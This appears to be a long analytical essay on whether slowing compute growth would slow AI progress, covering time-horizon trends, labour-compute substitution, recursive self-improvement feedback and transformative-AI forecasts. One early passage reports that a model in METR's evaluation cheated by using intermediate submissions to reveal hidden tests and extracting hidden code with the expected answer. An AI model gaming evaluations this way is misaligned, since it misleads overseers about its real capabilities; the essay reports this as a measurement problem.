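Growth in time horizons has sped up. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019 but four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses a later version of METR's tasks, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, for example 11-fold a year instead of fourfold.

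No published data show such a jump. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Even if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute as a year earlier, the total would have grown only 3.3-fold. Compute for experiments could have grown faster than total spending, but outsiders can't see how laboratories divide their compute.

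If compute didn't speed up, the change in the model must come from algorithms. With γ at 0.454, a four-month doubling time implies that effective compute grew nearly 100-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency must have risen from 3.4-fold to 24-fold. Under the second equation, that would require a large increase in experiment compute.

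Measurement error could explain part of the mismatch. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had and there was little left to show where it would fail. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". But the speed-up doesn't depend on the 12-hour figure. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled every 6.3 months. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled every 3.4 months, and if the true value was only 5 hours, it still doubled every 4.8 months. (The earlier estimates have errors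 of their own, so this is a rough check.)

Time horizons are even harder to estimate for later models. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much shorter if it counted runs with cheating as failures rather than successes. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

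METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score, so they may not resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI show much shorter horizons, and that the 80% horizon in these data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the tools improve. Still, if Naam is right, horizons on messy work may never have departed from the older trend, and there would be less for the model to explain.

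### What sped progress up

The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which may explain it. The model's measure of compute barely reflects the early growth of reinforcement learning, which used little compute, and it omits inference compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if reinforcement learning is responsible, its rapid growth can probably last little more than another year, and that if longer answers are responsible, progress should also soon return to its earlier rate. On this view, horizon growth would slow even if compute kept growing as it has, and proportionality might hold again after that.

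Evidence from Anthropic suggests that using AI in research can also speed up progress. In late 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

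Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. The scores of unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

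Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on growth in experiment compute as well as training compute, and experiment compute could have sped up independently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles compute, progress doubles, with compute supplying 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% would leave about 44% for AI itself, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

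However, experiment compute is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. Suppose that training compute kept growing fivefold a year, that methods had previously contributed as much as compute, and that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Under the compute-only model, experiment compute would then have to grow about 90-fold a year for progress to run 1.9 times as fast. Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, would require 13-fold growth. Epoch AI puts the growth of Anthropic's total compute spending at about fourfold.

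If the acceleration is real, labour probably matters more than it does in the main version of the model, and AI systems now supply a growing part of it. That would lessen the effect of a compute slowdown. In the version of the model that includes researchers, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 34% instead of 44% if effective research labour grew fivefold a year, rather than the 1.6-fold that Whitfill and colleagues assumed for human staff. But AI labour also needs chips, so a compute shortage could slow its growth too.

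## Whether algorithmic progress could continue without more compute

How much a compute shortage slows algorithmic progress depends on whether researchers can make up for the experiments they can no longer run. One view is that they mostly can't, because reasoning alone can't show whether a new training method will work, and testing it takes compute. Once their experiments used as little compute as possible, hiring more researchers would add little. Progress would then slow even if they ran the same number of experiments every year, because they find the easiest improvements first. Some methods also help only in large runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might never benefit from them.

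The opposing view is that researchers with plenty of time and few chips would choose experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. AI systems could eventually do far more of this work than people can.

### How far labour can replace compute

Suppose every experiment takes one researcher and one chip for a day. A laboratory with ten of each gets ten results a day, and would still get ten if it hired 90 more researchers. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. Now suppose that a researcher could get a result in a day by pure analysis, without a chip, and that a chip could get one without a researcher. The inputs would then be perfect substitutes. Ten of each would give 20 results a day, and 90 more researchers would raise that to 110.

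Real research lies somewhere in between, and economists often describe it with this formula:

research effort = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight of compute, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below one, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however much labour the laboratory adds. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with labour and compute weighted equally.

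| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5× | 50.5× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The middle rows differ little until labour has grown a great deal. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.71, it falls from 5.7 to 2.8 if that weight is two thirds, and rises to 16 if it is one third. A laboratory already short of compute therefore gains less from extra researchers than the table suggests.

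### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what laboratories buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If one input easily replaces the other, laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher:

log(research compute / staff) = elasticity × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

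A model fitted to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This means compute and labour are strong substitutes in the model.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The input is then research compute divided by training compute, which is the number of such experiments a lab can run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. The two estimates differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

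Neither estimate is reliable. Laboratories rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, even though the second version focuses on that number. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

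The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity below one means that compute would cap research effort, but if labour and compute have equal weights, the cap would be roughly 300 times the current level. When the elasticity is only slightly below one, compute hardly limits progress until labour has grown enormously.

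The distinction matters more for whether progress could keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu consider a case in which AI systems replace human researchers and improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity below one, progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas also became easier to find as methods improved. They find such a trend implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off the same acceleration.

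### What past innovations took to develop

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to make earlier discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

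Many of the algorithmic innovations took very little compute to develop. The original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which a single H100 at 40% utilization could do today in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

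Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the compute used to develop each innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, so at those rates the experiments have shrunk about 30-fold relative to the frontier over five years. This supports the view that researchers can learn from small experiments. But if the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a compute cap that would have done little harm in the past could then block most new work.

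Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, much of the later work that confirms a method at large scale, post-training, and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. But researchers had little reason to save compute, and could probably have made many of the same discoveries with less.

Counting innovations also gives them all equal weight. The Transformer would still have been developed under the cap, and Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves put its advantage over LSTMs at nearly 400-fold already at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chinchilla's compute allocation made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and finding it took hundreds of runs. Small experiments can therefore identify only some of the innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

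### The case against a tight limit

Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated AI research could set off rapidly accelerating progress without more hardware. Epoch AI objected that compute could stop such a cycle early, citing an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, the formula above would limit research to roughly six times its current pace.

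In reply, Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that figures from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Most also cover only short-run effects, before firms reorganise to use the extra workers, and long-run estimates of the elasticity are closer to one. AI systems that think quickly might complete such a reorganisation in days or weeks.

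The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of more workers but not of better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who were asked how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times as fast. On this view, a ceiling of six is implausibly low, because it would apply even to an unlimited number of researchers far better than any human.

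Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen for ten years because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

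That last argument is weaker for the leading laboratories. Their computing capacity has grown almost as fast as their training runs, so they may have lost few of their near-frontier experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate slowdown.

In the reply, which Forethought describes as a rough research note, Davidson thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. If it normally grows fifteenfold a year, that would be more than four years of progress in one. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden are more confident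 about a smaller jump. They give about a 60% chance that such an explosion fits over three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it fits in over ten.

### What AI systems contribute to research so far

Laboratories report that AI systems already do a growing part of their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, collects the self-reported figures below.

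| Company | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
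| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months (July 2026) |

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. Writing more lines of code may not lead to more discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but a 2025 experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The OpenAI figure also shows that automated research leaves a smaller share of research compute for experiments.

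METR tested more directly whether AI agents can keep finding improvements, by having them try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' improvements cost more at first (about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up), but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and later models may do better. Still, these experiments are small, so the result suggests that the agents ran out of good ideas rather than compute.

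Uneven AI abilities could also limit a speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total falls only by about half. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could also improve the other process.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to accelerate while compute and human staff stay constant. Better algorithms have to raise capability, capability has to raise research effort, and effort has to produce better algorithms, with enough gain at each step:

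return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is one. They take the last term from the trend in ECI scores, which implies that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. With a return of one, research effort has to rise by 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency to keep progress from slowing, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1/0.065).

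Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The condition would therefore hold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, it has risen by about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% efficiency gain raises research effort by only 0.6%, and the feedback fades.

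Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also applies only to labour, while research effort includes compute as well. If labour is a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort by only about 3% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, while research effort triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for acceleration, but the 3% estimate would not. However, OpenAI's shift of compute to coding models suggests that research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

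The 9% is also an average since early 2025. Newer models probably add more per point than older ones did, so the feedback could cross the threshold later. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

### More AI researchers on the same chips

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits this feedback into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute. If the supply of chips and the human staff stay fixed, both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating.

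If AI became more efficient but no more capable, the tasks it can't do would limit research capacity. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity to at most six times what people achieve alone. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370 times. If AI became more capable but no more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers would not grow.

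Tadepalli tests whether recent progress is fast enough by dividing the growth of each part by the growth of research inputs, measured by the number of laboratory staff. A ratio above one means that each doubling of research produces more than enough progress to bring about the next doubling.

| Part | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

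The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that previously only humans could do. The estimate assumes that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes a person.

Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of them. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

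The efficiency estimate combines four sources whose figures differ widely. One includes only the scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, about 9% a year. That figure alone would put the efficiency ratio at 0.1, far too low for acceleration. It may be the most relevant of the four if compute stopped growing, but it excludes better data and distillation, and it covers training models rather than running them.

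Tadepalli's model leaves out both experiment compute and training compute, so it covers only whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough on existing chips. Even if it could, a shortage of experiments or good training data might still stop the acceleration.

### Whether researchers would find methods for fixed compute

Training compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve. The usual formula multiplies efficiency by training compute, so capability can keep rising while compute stays the same. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative:

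capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose that the level of the algorithms, A, is 50 and training compute, T, is 100, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises capability to 10,000, but further improvements in A add nothing until compute grows. A laboratory with fixed compute could therefore discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

The formula illustrates what strong scale dependence would mean, and is not an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues conclusive evidence that the usual formula is wrong. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, partly because the experiments used such small models. He thinks automated researchers could plausibly overcome such a bottleneck.

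The appendix also offers a different explanation for why the biggest past gains depended on scale. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger runs and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for such methods, and so would AI systems told to improve themselves on existing chips. Academic groups with small budgets already do some of this work. Barnett likewise expects that scarcity would push researchers towards innovations that need less compute.

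This weakens any forecast based on past algorithmic progress, because that progress all took place while compute was growing. But a stronger incentive to find good small-scale methods doesn't guarantee that they exist. Chip shortages have given smaller developers that incentive for years, yet nobody has found a small-scale innovation known to rival the Transformer.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress they make. Replacing some of the people with AI agents would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

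## How forecasts of advanced AI depend on compute growth

To predict when AI will transform research or the economy, forecasters have often estimated how much compute it would take to train a system capable of this, then worked out when a developer could afford it. The idea is decades old. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec used the computing speed of the brain to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar calculations around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

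### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a detailed model. (TAI is transformative AI, with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.) In this model, a developer can train such a system once

compute required with 2020 methods / gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 ≤ spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

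Better algorithms lower the left side, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips raise the right.

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI would require, so Cotra used a probability distribution built from four biological quantities: the computation done over the whole of evolution, the computation done in a human lifetime, the computing power of the brain, and the information in the genome. These give widely different estimates. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites about 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution. It also gives an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, which works out to only about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years. Grok 4 was trained with 500 times that much compute and did not transform the economy, so the lifetime figure was too low, at least without an adjustment for how inefficiently models learn.

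In Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the compute needed to train it will be affordable by then. Her best guess was 46% by 2050. Her overall median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Some of her inputs now look too slow. For algorithms, she started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute required for image classifiers halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't yet optimise for it directly, as many do for a narrow test like image classification. Later estimates for language models put the halving time at about eight months or less. For chips, she considered doubling times for FLOP per dollar of roughly 2 to 3.5 years, and Epoch AI now measures 1.7 years. She also guessed that the most expensive unpublished training run of 2020 cost $2 million to $8 million,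 and five years later Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train.

The model's dates are very sensitive to these inputs. In a comparison for the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of required compute but replaced her inputs for chip prices, spending and algorithms with 2022 forecasts from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). This lowered the chance of TAI to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong by 2023, although they were made two years after Cotra's.

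### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI kept Cotra's comparison but estimated the required compute from text instead of biology. Its method, the Direct Approach, calculates how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it from an expert's. The closer the model's loss is to the lowest possible loss, the less evidence each token gives and the more the judge has to read. Epoch AI assumes that a model can do scientific work if the judge can't tell the difference within the length of a scientific paper. In its framework article, Epoch AI concludes that fewer than 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2022 methods. It treats this as a rough upper bound, since there may be ways to do the work that need less compute than imitating people.

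Epoch AI's estimate used the original Chinchilla constants, which later turned out to be inaccurate. For example, getting within 0.01 of the loss floor takes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the corrected constants and roughly a hundred times as much with the original ones. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that difference amounts to less than two years of growth.

The other parameters are the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. In 2023 Epoch AI built them into an interactive model, which counts TAI as achieved when

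algorithmic gain × spending × FLOP per dollar > compute required

Spending on one training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. Threefold growth gives $550 million in 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The model caps this spending at between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. With threefold growth, spending would reach the lower cap in 2028 and the upper one in 2032. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world economy, at around 2% a year. The model therefore already includes a sharp slowdown in compute growth, though the date is uncertain.

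It predicts a smaller effect from a halt in chip progress, because it assumes that chips would stay in use for longer. It puts a chip's useful life at 1.2 / (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly improvement in speed. That is three years if chips improve by 30% a year and twelve if they stop improving. With no improvement, each dollar would therefore buy four times as much computation over a chip's life, which would make up for several years of lost progress.

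With these assumptions, the model gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Its median was 2029 and its 90th percentile 2084. The framework article also gives its author's own median, 2045, which allows for regulation, other delays and errors in the model.

Neither of these forecasts accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The article uses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson to show how much this could matter. In the model, full automation arrives around 2040 if partly automated research and production speed up further progress, and in 2053 if they don't.

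### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes that feedback. It extrapolates METR's time horizons, rather than using brains or text, to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

In the model, training compute is a factor in effective compute, and experiment compute limits how fast software improves. The model uses projections of both, and of the number of researchers, for the leading company. Growth in all three slows over time because the group expects limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting.

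With the forecaster Eli Lifland's median parameters, the new model put a closely related milestone in December 2031, five years later than the previous version, which the group used for its *AI 2027* scenario. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the delay, and treating experiment compute as a limit on research accounted for about another. The largest part, two years, came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. In most simulations, software contributes more to progress than compute does, but software progress itself depends on experiments.

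*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two more ways to set the Automated Coder threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. The forecasting model also began to simulate the leading company's training runs, so that better methods take effect only once the company has trained a new AI with them, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute. But the model still used compute projections from December, and Halstead now expected higher spending, so it may have included more of a slowdown than he expected.

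The August post also clarified, as earlier posts had not, that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. This assumption rules out deliberate restraint but not a shortage of chips or power. A forecast of what will actually happen would therefore have to be later, by an amount that depends on politics.

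### Early or much later

If capability depends on effective compute, the chance of reaching transformative AI in a given year depends on how likely the required compute is to fall within the range that effective compute grows through that year. The framework article centres its estimate of the required compute on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Near the middle of that distribution, a year of fifteenfold growth in effective compute covers about 16% of the probability. If spending and methods stood still and only chips improved, effective compute would grow 1.43-fold in a year and cover 2%.

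Compute can't grow fivefold a year for long, so the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year should be highest during this fast growth and drop afterwards. If it doesn't arrive by the time growth slows, it will probably take much longer.

Suppose that, if transformative AI hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving is 15% in each year from 2027 to 2029 and 2% a year from 2030. The chance that it arrives before 2030 is then 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, and the 2030s add only 11 percentage points. The median arrival year is 2040, but 2040 is no more likely than the years around it. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by the start of 2030, the median would move to about 2064.

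These numbers are made up, and the result depends on how abruptly the chance falls:

| From 2030 | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | 2040 or later | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance drops to 2% at once | 39% | 11% | 50% | 2040 |
| Chance falls to 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3%, then 2% | 39% | 23% | 38% | 2031 |
| Half a chance that AI-led research keeps it at 15%, otherwise 2% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 2032 |
| Chance stays at 15% | 39% | 49% | 12% | 2031 |

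A gradual slowdown is more likely than a sudden stop, and it would close much of the gap. The longer lead times Epoch AI describes would slow compute growth a little more with each tenfold expansion, rather than stop it in a particular year. Methods would probably keep improving too. If efficiency kept improving 1.7-fold a year while spending stopped, the yearly chance would fall to about 5% instead of 2%, and the median would be around the start of 2034.

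Progress could also continue through a compute slowdown if AI systems took over the work that growing compute has done. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the main evidence that this may have begun. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that new data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the company's acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so the episode doesn't show that AI systems doing research could keep up the pace on a fixed stock of chips.

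As the argument implies, published forecasts give advanced AI a higher chance per year in the near term than later. The framework article's probabilities imply a yearly chance of about 7% from mid-2027 to the end of 2029, 4% in the early 2030s and 2% in the 2040s. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085. Halstead's August 2026 forecast falls off less steeply. It gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, or about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the next five years.

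This is weaker support than it seems, because a long tail can also come from doubts about the whole approach. Lifland's model gave a 90th percentile of 2062, but he moved it to 2085 to account for ways the model might be wrong.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures timelines got much shorter during 2026, mostly for reasons other than compute. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed and he now thought an 80% horizon of one year, rather than three, would be enough.

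In response to METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% for such a large speed-up by November.

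These dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The full model includes slower compute growth and gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched METR's finding. The simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, continue recent trends in research ability or automation and have no separate term for compute. This omission matters little over so short a period, because most of the data centres that will open in 2027 are already under construction, but it would matter a great deal if the milestone were not reached on time.

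Others who read the same evidence were less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Naam rejects this kind of extrapolation altogether because he finds much shorter horizons in real work. His objection is about measurement, so it would apply whether or not compute growth slowed.

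Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, once the compute used for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute. His argument doesn't require growth in total compute to slow, so a hardware slowdown would slow progress further. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute growth slows from about 2028. Their forecast that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033 also assumes that AI doesn't set off a self-reinforcing cycle of software progress.

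Expert panels have given much later dates, though the ones cited here predate the progress of 2026. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, or 2116 under another definition. The gap probably reflects the wording more than any view about chips, and we can't tell from the answers what the respondents assumed about compute. The superforecasters of 2022 did give explicit compute forecasts. They were more sceptical about transformative AI than Cotra's model implied when run with their inputs, so slow compute growth only partly explains their late dates.

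The second *International AI Safety Report* gives three plausible scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 instead of a date for advanced AI. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply. A shortage of data or energy could cause the plateau, and AI systems that speed up AI research could cause the acceleration. Only the plateau scenario includes a slowdown of this kind.
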